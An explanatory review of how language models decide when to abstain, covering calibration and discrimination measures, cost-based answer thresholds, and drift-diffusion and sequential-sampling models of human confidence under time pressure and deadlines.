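# How Limits on Compute, Time Pressure and User Demands Affect When AI Models Decline to Answer

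## What it means for a model to abstain well

In research on language models, abstention means declining to answer a question because the answer is too likely to be wrong or because nobody could answer the question as posed. Models can write equally fluent replies whether or not they have reliable information, so readers often cannot tell which replies to trust. Researchers therefore study when models abstain, and whether that changes when a model has fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) to reason with, when it must answer by a deadline, or when a user objects or insists.

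Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The model could have hedged by giving a date but marking it as uncertain, in words or with a probability. It could also have abstained. A random date is right about one time in 365, so abstaining was the sensible choice unless there was no penalty for a wrong date.

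*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses the word more broadly to include refusals of requests that could do harm. The reason for these refusals is the harm an answer could do. A model asked how to make a nerve agent should decline however likely its answer is to be correct, and a correct answer would be worse than a wrong one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test set of questions that call for abstention, therefore excludes refusals based on policy, safety or copyright.

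Both groups count some hedged answers as abstentions, so two published abstention rates may not measure the same behaviour. The measured rate also depends on how abstentions are counted. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, checked automatic graders against 240 carefully labelled replies. A language model grader agreed with the labels on 97.1% of the replies, while a program that matched fixed phrases and listed answers agreed on 83.8%.

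### Unknown and unanswerable questions

DeepSeek-V3 did not know Kalai's birthday, but that question has an answer. Other questions can't be answered as asked. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out, so neither a larger model nor more time to reason would help. Missing context is one of six situations in which abstaining is the correct response on AbstentionBench. The others are questions that have no agreed answer, rest on a false premise, have answers that may have changed since the model's training, ask for a personal opinion, or are unclear in intent.

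Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, call the gap in the birthday example "model uncertainty" and the gap in the dog example "data uncertainty". They separate the two because a web search may supply a birthday, while only the owner can supply the dog's weight. They had 18 models either answer or declare which kind of uncertainty applied, and scored the declarations with F1, a measure out of 100 that rewards catching the relevant cases without false alarms. On questions that needed factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 at identifying data uncertainty, where the question itself was defective, and 29.0 at identifying model uncertainty. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 69.8 and 4.0. This imbalance is common but not universal. GPT-5 mini did better at identifying model uncertainty on hard mathematics (89.5) than data uncertainty on problems with missing information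 (60.2).

A benchmark can mark good abstention as bad if it doesn't distinguish questions that have no answer from questions the model can't answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench labels each question only as answerable or unanswerable. Those labels count a model as abstaining needlessly when it rightly declines a solvable mathematics problem far beyond its ability.

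### Confidence and how to measure it

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. Researchers can estimate it by using the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens, by asking the model to state a number, or by showing the model its answer and comparing the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False". These estimates can differ for the same answer, and none is guaranteed to match the model's actual chance of being right.

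Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is correct on 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence. The usual summary is expected calibration error, for which a perfect score is zero. To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between mean confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

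Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

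A model can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. Suppose two models give the same ten answers, six of them right.

| Answer | Outcome | Confidence, model A | Confidence, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 2 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 4 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 7 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 |
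| 8 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 9 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.60 and is right 60% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence. Model B is badly overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.91 and a calibration error of 0.37, yet its AUROC is 1 because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, so lower is better. Model A scores 0.24 and model B scores 0.29.

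Model B is much better for abstention because its fault can be corrected. With some labelled answers, an engineer can fit a curve that maps 0.95 to nearly 1 and 0.85 to nearly 0. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, recalibrate their models with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They note that this leaves AUROC unchanged because it preserves the order of the confidences. Recalibration can't make model A better at abstaining, because any curve would map its ten identical confidences to the same number.

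Two further measures describe what a model does when it is allowed to decline. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. (Many papers report selective risk, which is one minus selective accuracy.) It is easy to raise either coverage or selective accuracy if the other is allowed to fall. A model that answers only the question it is most confident about may reach 100% selective accuracy, but its coverage would be too low for it to be useful.

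Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, does not show the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

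### The break-even threshold

How confident should a model be before it answers? That depends on what a mistake costs relative to a correct answer. Let a correct answer score 1, a wrong answer minus L, and abstention 0. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which rearranges to

p > L/(1 + L).

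The right-hand side is the break-even threshold. When the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct answer (L = 1), the threshold is 0.5. When the penalty is three times the reward (L = 3), it is 0.75. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) proposes a "High-Stakes" setting with L = 20, where the threshold is about 0.95. Most exams and most AI benchmarks don't penalize mistakes (L = 0), so the threshold is zero and a model should always guess. Both Moon and Terven et al. trace the threshold rule to work by C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper established when an automatic classifier should reject a case.

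Papers write the scoring in different but equivalent ways. In the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, abstaining earns credit and errors carry no penalty. If "I don't know" earns 75% of the marks, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, which is the same threshold as with L = 3. The formula changes if abstaining or waiting carries its own penalty, or if a hedged answer can earn partial credit.

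No general value of L exists. In the same paper's example, an invented expansion of an acronym does less damage than an invented weight limit for a lift. OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which implies that L is positive but doesn't specify its size.

The two models in the table show how much the rule depends on good confidence estimates. When L = 3, the threshold is 0.75. Model A's confidence is always 0.60, so it abstains on all ten questions and scores 0. Because it is well calibrated, it avoids the score of 6 − 12 = −6 it would get by answering everything, but it can't score above 0 because its confidence doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers. Model B's confidences are all above 0.75, so it answers everything and scores −6. Its confidence does discriminate, so raising its threshold to 0.90, or recalibrating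 it and keeping the threshold at 0.75, would make it answer only the six questions it gets right and score 6.

In principle, the rule also covers unanswerable questions. No definite dose is correct for a dog of unknown weight, so p is near zero and the model should abstain at almost any L. In practice, a model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether a question can be answered. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five small open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Confidence read from their outputs separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false premise, the AUROC was close to chance (0.50 to 0.58).

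The models' internal activations held more information, though how much is unclear. A classifier trained on them reached 0.97 or better on the first set of questions, but one trained only on the words of the question reached 0.87, so much of the signal may come from vocabulary. On the Reddit questions, the activation classifier reached 0.69 to 0.73. Wagner proposes running two checks, one on whether the question has an answer and one on whether the model's answer is right. On the 8-billion-parameter model, with the same caps on both kinds of error, two thresholds let through 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold.

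### What pressure can change

In this report, pressure means fewer tokens, less time, or demands from the user. Each can affect the evidence a model has gathered when it commits to an answer, the confidence it derives from that evidence, or the threshold that confidence must pass before the model answers. The last two come from research on people and animals, which treats forming confidence and acting on it as separate stages. Kumaran and colleagues apply those stages to language models, but they take the confidence as already formed. Explaining the effects of token and time limits also requires the earlier evidence stage, because these limits can stop a model before it has worked through the problem.

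If a token limit cuts a model off halfway through a long calculation, the model has less evidence and is less likely to be right. If its confidence falls to match, it stays calibrated and can still decide well when to abstain. If its confidence doesn't fall, it will answer questions it should now decline, even though its threshold for answering hasn't changed. An instruction to reply at once might lower that threshold without changing the model's evidence or confidence. A user's objection might lower the model's confidence even if it contains no new facts.

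Some of these changes are justified. An objection that contains a good argument should change a model's confidence. If a user says that a rough guess will do, L is lower, and the threshold should be lower too. Insistence that doesn't change L is not a reason to lower the threshold.

For the same reason, a model that abstains more under pressure may be behaving correctly. With L = 3 and plenty of tokens, a calibrated model might have a confidence of 0.9 on 70 of 100 questions and 0.4 on the other 30. It answers the 70, for an expected score of 42. If halving the tokens leaves only 40 questions at 0.9 and the other 60 at 0.5, the same threshold gives 40 answers and an expected score of 24. Abstention rises from 30% to 60%, although the model's calibration and threshold haven't changed. If the model had kept its abstention rate at 30% by also answering 30 of the doubtful questions, it would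 have lost an average of one point on each, and its expected score would have been −6.

Models can also abstain more for reasons that have little to do with confidence or stakes. Moon gave twelve versions of four small open models a stated threshold of 0.75, then added one line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

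Signal-detection theory separates a model's ability to recognize when it should abstain from its readiness to abstain. A hit is an abstention where the model should abstain, and a false alarm is an abstention where it should not. Sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and the criterion is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the model tells the two kinds of case apart better, and a higher c means it abstains less readily.

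*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, applies these formulas to successive DeepSeek models. Sensitivity barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76. These scores imply that abstention fell from roughly 56% to 46% of the tasks that called for it, and from about 13% to 8% of the tasks that did not. The newer model had become readier to act, though the first drop alone could be mistaken for a decline in its ability to recognise when to stop. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, describe a similar case in two models deciding whether to call a software tool. The models had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

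Selective accuracy can mislead in the same way. Jurayj and colleagues found that giving a model more tokens at a fixed high threshold can lower the accuracy of its answers, because harder questions now reach the threshold and the model answers more of them. A fairer comparison holds coverage equal. Moon does this by using a separate confidence score to drop as many questions as the model declined, then counting how many correct answers each method discarded.

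## How sequential-sampling models explain when people stop and how sure they feel

People, like language models with a token limit, often have to answer before they have all the evidence. Sequential-sampling models are psychologists' well-tested account of how people decide when to stop. In these models, noisy evidence adds up over time until it meets a stopping rule. Researchers built them to explain quick choices by people and animals, and whether language models contain anything similar is a separate question. Sequential-sampling models are useful because collecting less evidence, collecting worse evidence and leaning towards one answer from the start each affect choices, response times and confidence differently.

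### Wald's sequential test

The stopping rule comes from statistics. Around the Second World War, George Barnard and Abraham Wald independently developed a way to choose between two hypotheses while the data are still coming in. Wald's version appeared in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945).

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, both equally likely beforehand, and the task is to find out which. A head is 1.5 times as likely with the 60% coin as with the 40% coin, so each head adds log 1.5, about 0.41, to a running total, and each tail subtracts the same amount. This total is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and tossing stops when it reaches an upper or a lower bound.

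If the bounds are at six more heads than tails and six more tails than heads, the odds that the answer is right are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, which is 92% accuracy. Reaching a bound takes about 25 tosses on average. Fixing the number of tosses in advance and going with the majority would take nearly 50 for the same accuracy. The sequential test needs fewer tosses because it stops early when they happen to be one-sided and continues when they are mixed. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

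### The drift-diffusion model

If observations arrive faster and faster, Wald's running total becomes a continuous, jittery path. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, show that the limit is the drift-diffusion model, the most widely used of the sequential-sampling models. In a typical experiment a person watches a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and decides whether the overall movement is to the left or to the right. The model represents the evidence so far by a single number, x, which is positive when the evidence favours the correct option and negative when it favours the wrong one. Over a short time dt it changes by

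dx = v dt + dW.

Here v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence builds up towards the correct option. It is higher when more of the dots move together. The term dW is noise, a random step with mean zero and variance dt, which makes x wander and sometimes carries it to the wrong side.

The starting point is the initial value of x, which is zero for somebody with no leaning either way. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026), a review of such models in road traffic, gives the example of a driver who tends to accept gaps whatever the approaching car is doing, and so has a starting point nearer to "go". Deliberation ends when x reaches a bound, at a for the correct option or −a for the wrong one. To get the full response time, the model adds non-decision time, which covers the brain processing the display before deliberation and the hand moving after it.

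With a starting point of zero, two short formulas describe the results:

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av).

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows, so when av is large, the mean time is close to a/v, the distance divided by the speed. When av is small, noise often carries x to one of the bounds before the drift has much effect, so the mean time is shorter than a/v. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) gives the corresponding formulas for other starting points, and for correct and wrong choices separately.

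### The speed-accuracy trade-off

The table applies the formulas to a drift of 0.5, with time in arbitrary units.

| Bound (a) | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 4 | 98% | 7.71 |

Lowering the bound from 2 to 1 reduces the time taken by 70% and accuracy by 15 percentage points, an example of the speed-accuracy trade-off. As the bound rises, each extra unit of time adds less accuracy. Raising the bound from 1 to 2 adds 15 points and takes 2.1 more units of time, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds another 10 points and takes 4.7 more units.

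Halving the drift to 0.25 while keeping the bound at 2 also lowers accuracy to 73%, the same as lowering the bound to 1 did. But the mean time rises from 3.05 to 3.70, whereas lowering the bound cut it to 0.92. We therefore can't distinguish a hasty person from one with a harder problem by accuracy alone, but we can if we also measure time.

Experiments support this division. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, report that difficulty affects the quality of the evidence, while instructions to be fast or accurate affect how much evidence people require. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision*, found that stronger stimuli made people both faster and more accurate, as a higher drift should. In a harder test, Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence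 and Decision Time*, fitted a related model to six people's response times without using data on which choices were right, and it closely predicted each person's accuracy.

Sometimes the experimenter fixes the viewing time T, and the person then picks whichever option x favours. Accuracy is Φ(v√T), where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability on the normal curve. With a drift of 0.5 and T = 3.05, that is 81%. A person free to stop at a bound of 2 takes 3.05 units on average and gets 88%. Matching that accuracy with a fixed viewing time would require about 5.6 units because, as with the coin, a fixed time is longer than necessary for some decisions and too short for others.

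In the basic model, wrong choices take as long on average as right ones. Real data often differ, and Bogacz and colleagues describe two additions to the model that account for the difference. If the drift varies from trial to trial, errors are slower than correct choices, because most of them come from trials with a low drift. If the starting point varies, errors are faster, because most of them start near the wrong bound.

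### Confidence at the bound

How sure should somebody be on reaching a bound? Suppose x has some value at time t, the difficulty is known, and both options were equally likely beforehand. The likelihood of that value is proportional to exp(−(x − vt)²/2t) if the drift is v and to exp(−(x + vt)²/2t) if it is −v. Dividing one by the other cancels everything that depends on time and leaves e^(2vx). The probability that the favoured option is correct is therefore

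1/(1 + e^(−2vx)).

At the bound, x equals a, so this formula becomes the accuracy formula. With a drift of 0.5, confidence on every choice is 0.88 when the bound is 2 and 0.73 when the bound is 1. Both figures are perfectly calibrated. The bound is different from the confidence threshold for answering. If that threshold is fixed at 0.75, a person who lowers the bound from 2 to 1 should go from answering every question to declining every question.

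Such confidence has no discrimination, like model A's in the earlier table. People's confidence, by contrast, varies from one choice to the next, is higher on average when they are right, and is usually lower when they have taken longer.

One way to explain the effect of time is to assume that people don't know how hard each question is. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a drift of 1, and half are hard, with a drift of 0.25. With the bound at 2, a person gets 98% of the easy questions and 73% of the hard ones right. Easy questions also tend to finish sooner, so they make up 68% of the choices that end at time 1 but only 17% of those that end at time 6. A slow decision therefore means the question was probably hard, and the chance of being right falls from 90% at time 1 to 77% at time 6, even though the accumulated evidence is 2 in both cases.

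Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, derive a formula for a more general case, in which the drift varies continuously. It ranks choices by

X/(1 − γ + γt),

where X is the evidence for the chosen option and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The more the drift varies compared with the other sources of noise, the larger γ is. If the drift never varies, γ is 0 and time drops out, as it did above. If γ is 0.5, evidence of 2 scores 2 at time 1 and only 0.57 at time 6. The questions themselves needn't differ in difficulty for this to apply. It is enough that a person's attention varies, so that the same display yields better evidence on some trials than on others. A bound that falls as a decision drags on would also make slow choices less certain, since they would rest on less evidence.

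Within a condition, people are less confident in choices that take longer, but confidence need not be lower in slower people or slower conditions. If an experimenter asks for accuracy rather than speed, people raise their bounds, and their choices become slower, more accurate and more confident. Pooling fast and slow conditions could therefore hide the negative relation between time and confidence, or reverse it.

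### Does time itself lower confidence?

Confidence might fall with decision time only because harder decisions usually take longer and leave people less sure. Kiani and colleagues tried to separate the effects of time and difficulty. Their participants judged whether dots were moving up or down, and used a single eye movement to choose one of two bars and show their confidence by where on the bar they looked. Confidence fell as response time rose, even among trials with the same strength of motion, for both errors and correct choices.

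In a second experiment, with five people, the researchers lengthened decisions without adding useful evidence. On half of the trials with the weakest motion, they replayed the preceding 160 milliseconds of the display in reverse to cancel the evidence it had just provided. Responses took about 223 milliseconds longer on average. Accuracy did not detectably change, but confidence fell by about as much as expected from the extra time.

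This is good evidence that elapsed time has an effect of its own, though the manipulation was imperfect. Reversing the display does not reverse the noise in the brain, and accuracy may have declined slightly. Kiani and colleagues checked whether that decline could explain the result, and found that for four of the five people, confidence fell by more than the usual link between accuracy and confidence would predict.

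The drop in confidence was also a kind of mistake, because accuracy was roughly unchanged. Time is generally a good clue to difficulty, but it misleads people when something else causes the delay.

### Races between accumulators

Confidence depends on more than decision time. Among choices that took equally long, people in the first experiment were more confident when the motion was stronger. The drift-diffusion model can't account for this difference, because x is always at the bound when a choice occurs, so only time distinguishes one choice from another.

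Race models provide more information about confidence because they keep a separate running total of evidence for each option. The first total to reach its bound determines the choice, and the further behind the losing total is, the more reason there is for confidence. Kiani and colleagues model confidence using both this gap and the time taken to decide. The two totals must be partly independent, because if one always fell by as much as the other rose, the loser's position would add no information. This independence makes the decision less efficient, since the most efficient method is to subtract the evidence for one option from the evidence for the other. Bogacz and colleagues show that a race between fully independent totals is not optimal.

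van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, tested the combined account on four people who moved a handle to one of four targets, for left or right with high or low confidence. Removing time from the model made its fit much worse for most participants, and removing the gap between the totals made it worse still. The scoring system made it worthwhile to report high confidence whenever the chance of being right was above two-thirds. The fitted thresholds were 0.71, 0.78, 0.71 and 0.75, so these people were a little cautious but close to the break-even point. They had a limit on evidence that ended their deliberation and a separate limit on confidence that governed what they reported.

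*The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision* (Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman, 2012) reports results that count against the idea that confidence comes from the gap in evidence between two options. The study measured how small random fluctuations in a display affected people's answers. Evidence for the chosen option and evidence against the other influenced the choice about equally, but confidence depended mainly on early evidence for the chosen option and was almost unaffected by evidence for the alternative. The same asymmetry appeared in a task with moving dots and in one with flickering bars, although only five people did the flickering-bar task. A person who judges confidence this way would be too sure whenever both options have strong support.

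The other result comes from recordings in two monkeys. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) found that neurons on the winning side carried more information about whether the choice was right than neurons on the losing side. The reverse would be expected if the winning total always finished at the same level. A decoder could separate right from wrong choices with an AUROC of 0.72 using the activity of winning-side neurons just before the monkey responded. The average activity of these neurons did reach a standard level, but some fired more when the motion was strong and others when the decision had taken longer. The monkeys never reported their confidence, so the recordings show only that the information was available to them.

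### Evidence that arrives after the choice

Confidence can also draw on evidence that came too late for the decision. Visual information takes a few hundred milliseconds to affect a movement, so the brain is still processing some of it when a person commits to a choice. If x keeps changing after it reaches the bound, this late evidence will tend to support correct choices and undermine wrong ones, so confidence can be higher for correct choices even if every question is equally difficult.

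In the experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, the dots vanished when people started to move their hand, but people sometimes changed direction partway, revising their choice, their confidence or both on 2.0% to 8.8% of trials. The motion shown in roughly the last 400 milliseconds did not affect their initial answers, but it did predict the revisions. This late motion had supported their choice when their confidence changed from low to high, and had gone against their choice when it changed from high to low. Revised confidence also distinguished right choices from wrong ones better than initial confidence did.

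In a preregistered study by Calder-Travis and colleagues, 48 people judged which of two flickering patches contained more dots. When people chose when to answer, evidence from before the decision affected confidence less than evidence still being processed, once response time was taken into account. This is a distinctive prediction of models with a bound, because everyone who stops at a given time has the same accumulated evidence, so only later evidence can change their confidence. When the experimenters ended the display at an unpredictable moment, the earlier evidence mattered more.

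In that second condition, people tended to choose correctly more often after longer displays, as expected, but surprisingly their confidence did not rise with viewing time. In the models that best fitted the data overall, elapsed time lowered confidence, but not by the right amount for the task. People seem to use a sensible rule but adjust for time by the wrong amount, perhaps because they received no feedback after each trial to help them correct it.

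Researchers still dispute how much of a person's confidence arises after the choice. *Flexible Relations Between Confidence and Confidence RTs in Post-Decisional Models of Confidence* (Herregods, Vermeylen and Desender, 2024) presents a model in which evidence keeps accumulating after the choice until it reaches one of a second pair of bounds, which determine when the person reports confidence. Some people report high confidence quickly and others slowly, and the model reproduces both patterns. However, fitting both gives little support to a model flexible enough to fit either, and this one failed to reproduce people's tendency to give their most common rating fastest. Herregods and colleagues say there is no strong evidence that confidence arises only after the choice, and people's ability to report their choice and confidence in a single eye movement suggests that it doesn't.

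In nearly all of these accounts, confidence depends on the evidence and on how long it took to gather, and late evidence can revise it. They differ over whether the brain keeps one running total of evidence or two, but this difference matters less for working out what has changed under pressure.

### Telling one change from another

The baseline in the table is a drift of 0.5, a bound of 2 and a starting point of zero, with one change made at a time. The last column assumes that the person calculates confidence from x using the formula for a known difficulty and doesn't know about any change in drift or starting point. The last two rows favour one option even though both are still equally likely to be correct.

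| Change | Accuracy | Mean decision time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 3.05 | 0.88, which is right |
| Bound lowered to 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.73, which is right |
| Drift halved to 0.25 | 73% | 3.70 | 0.88, which is too high |
| Starting point moved by 0.5 | 94% when the favoured option is correct, 79% when it isn't | 2.48 and 3.33 | 0.88, but favoured choices are right 82% of the time and the others 92% |
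| Drift biased by 0.17 | 94% and 79% | 2.61 and 3.50 | 0.88, but favoured choices are right 82% of the time and the others 92% |

A lower bound is the least harmful of these changes, because confidence falls along with accuracy. It may even improve discrimination, since Calder-Travis and colleagues list as an established finding that confidence predicts accuracy better when people are told to be fast. Hurried people may take longer between choosing and rating their confidence, which would give late evidence more time to affect the rating. Alternatively, elapsed time may blunt confidence less when the decision is short. The finding concerns hurried choices, and hurried confidence ratings might not show the same benefit.

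A lower drift is more dangerous because somebody who is tired or distracted, and doesn't allow for it, will be overconfident. Using time as a clue to difficulty helps, because a low drift slows decisions and so lowers confidence. If the bound also falls, decisions may be quick despite the poor evidence, and time no longer provides that clue.

A shifted starting point and a biased drift have almost the same effect on how often each option is chosen, and their mean decision times are similar. Distinguishing them requires comparing fast choices with slow ones. On trials where the favoured option is wrong, a shifted starting point means that only 62% of choices made at time 1 are correct, but accuracy is back to 88% by time 6 because the head start matters less as evidence comes in. With a biased drift, accuracy on these trials is 79% at both times.

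The biases also differ in how decision time affects the gap between confidence and accuracy. With a shifted starting point, favoured choices are right 82% of the time however long they take. With a biased drift, they are right 86% of the time at time 1 but 73% at time 6, while confidence stays at 0.88. Accuracy falls because the person misreads every new piece of evidence in the same direction, so the error grows as they deliberate.

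Shifting the starting point is the right way to include prior knowledge that one option is more likely. The table's shift of 0.5 would be appropriate only if the favoured option were correct 62% of the time. Confidence of 0.88 would then be accurate for both options.

People's biases often lie in the drift. Urai, de Gee and colleagues (2019), in *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation*, studied the habit of repeating or avoiding one's previous answer, which researchers had usually attributed to the starting point. Across six datasets, a bias in drift explained which people tended to repeat their answers, and a shift in starting point did not. The habit appeared in slow choices as well as fast ones. Deliberate changes in bias can also act through the drift. *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* (2019) compared conditions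 that encouraged people to report a target readily or cautiously, and found that a model with a changing drift bias fitted the data better than one with a changing starting point. An instruction that seems to affect only how readily people respond may therefore change how they weigh the evidence.

Pooling the data can hide a bias of this kind. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat* (2022) points out that a drift bias towards one side makes trials easier when that side is correct and harder when the other side is. In the combined data, errors are then slower than correct choices, as they also are when the difficulty of the trials itself varies. Separating the trials by which option was correct distinguishes the two causes.

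Pressure could also change confidence without changing the choice. In the model of Herregods and colleagues, the evidence that builds up after a choice has its own starting point. Shifting that starting point makes a person more inclined to report high or low confidence but doesn't affect accuracy or decision time. If pressure changed reported confidence while the answers and their speed stayed the same, that would suggest it had affected this later stage rather than the evidence behind the choice.

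## What people do, and should do, when a deadline meets an option to pass

The basic drift-diffusion model keeps its bounds at the same height however long a decision takes. That is a good policy when time is unlimited, but someone with one second left who still insists on strong evidence will probably miss the deadline. The option to pass instead of answering also changes the best policy.

### Working back from the deadline

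Backward induction finds the best policy by starting at the last moment, when the choice is simple, and working back to the beginning. The coin from the previous section lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Suppose the number of tosses is limited, each toss takes 1 point off the score, and a wrong answer takes off 100.

With no tosses left, one can only name the side that is ahead. The last toss is worth taking if heads and tails are level, because it cuts the chance of error from 50% to 40%, which saves 10 points on average, while a toss loses only 1. If either side is ahead, even by one, the toss is a waste, because at most it can bring the two sides level, which gives no reason to switch.

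When two tosses are left and one side leads by one, the next toss has a 48% chance of bringing the sides level. The final toss would then be worth a net 9 points, so the chance of reaching it is worth about 4.3 points, more than the 1 point deducted for the next toss. Repeating this calculation gives the whole policy.

| Tosses left | Lead at which to stop | Chance of being right at that lead |
|---|---|---|
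| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 69% |
| 3 to 9 | 3 | 77% |
| 10 or more | 4 | 84% |

The bound falls because a toss is often useful only because it might make later tosses worthwhile, and fewer of those remain as the limit approaches. Rapoport and Burkheimer (1971) found such falling bounds for people who can buy a limited number of observations.

People may not know exactly when time will run out, or may misjudge how much has passed. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, prove that the best bounds still move towards each other when the deadline is random, as long as it never becomes less imminent as time passes. Waiting one more step adds at least the penalty for one observation and brings the deadline closer, so the range of beliefs that justify continuing can only shrink. In their simulations, greater uncertainty about the deadline lowered the best bounds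 and made them fall earlier. They predict that people with a poorer sense of time should answer sooner and make more mistakes.

Their proof assumes that the penalty for missing the deadline is at least as large as the average penalty for guessing. If the penalty for missing it is small, someone who is very unsure may prefer to let the time run out as a way of passing, and the range for continuing may widen instead.

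### When constant bounds are best

In the coin example, the best stopping point stays at a lead of four as long as ten or more tosses remain. *Psychological Models of Deferred Decision Making* (Busemeyer and Rapoport, 1988) reports the same pattern from the 1971 analysis. If the penalty for each observation is constant, the bounds should be constant until few observations are left. If the penalty grows, as when each further X-ray does more harm to a patient, the bounds should fall from the start. If it shrinks, the bounds should first rise, then fall near the limit. With no limit and a constant penalty, the best policy is Wald's test, which has constant bounds.

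These results assume that the difficulty is known. *Time-varying decision boundaries* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) considers somebody who faces many decisions in a row, doesn't know how hard each one is, and wants to earn as much as possible per unit of time. Even with no deadline and no penalty for gathering evidence, the best bounds fall over the course of a decision when some of the questions are very hard, and reach zero if some contain no information. If the evidence is still weak after a long time, that suggests the current question is one of these, and the time would be better spent on the next. If the questions are a mixture of easy and medium ones, the best bounds stay constant or rise.

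*Normative decision rules in changing environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2022) studies a decider who knows in advance that the reward for a correct answer will change partway through. If the reward starts very low and then rises, the best policy is to wait for the rise before answering, however strong the evidence. If it starts very high and then drops, the bounds (how much evidence the decider requires before answering) should fall to zero just before the drop.

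### How closely people follow these policies

Busemeyer and Rapoport asked six people to play doctors deciding which of two diseases a patient had. They could buy as many tests as they liked, and each test pointed to the right disease 65% of the time. In one condition, a test cost a quarter of a cent and a wrong diagnosis cost 25 cents, the same ratio as in the coin example. The best rule was again to stop at a lead of four, when four more tests pointed to one disease than to the other.

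People almost always named the disease that was ahead, but they often stopped too soon. They ended 11% of sequences after three tests or fewer, before a lead of four was possible. In 7%, they continued after the first test gave a lead of one, but later stopped with a lead of one or none. They therefore accepted weaker evidence as a sequence went on, even though the price hadn't changed and there was no limit. People did the same in a second experiment that kept the totals on the screen, so forgetting the count doesn't explain it.

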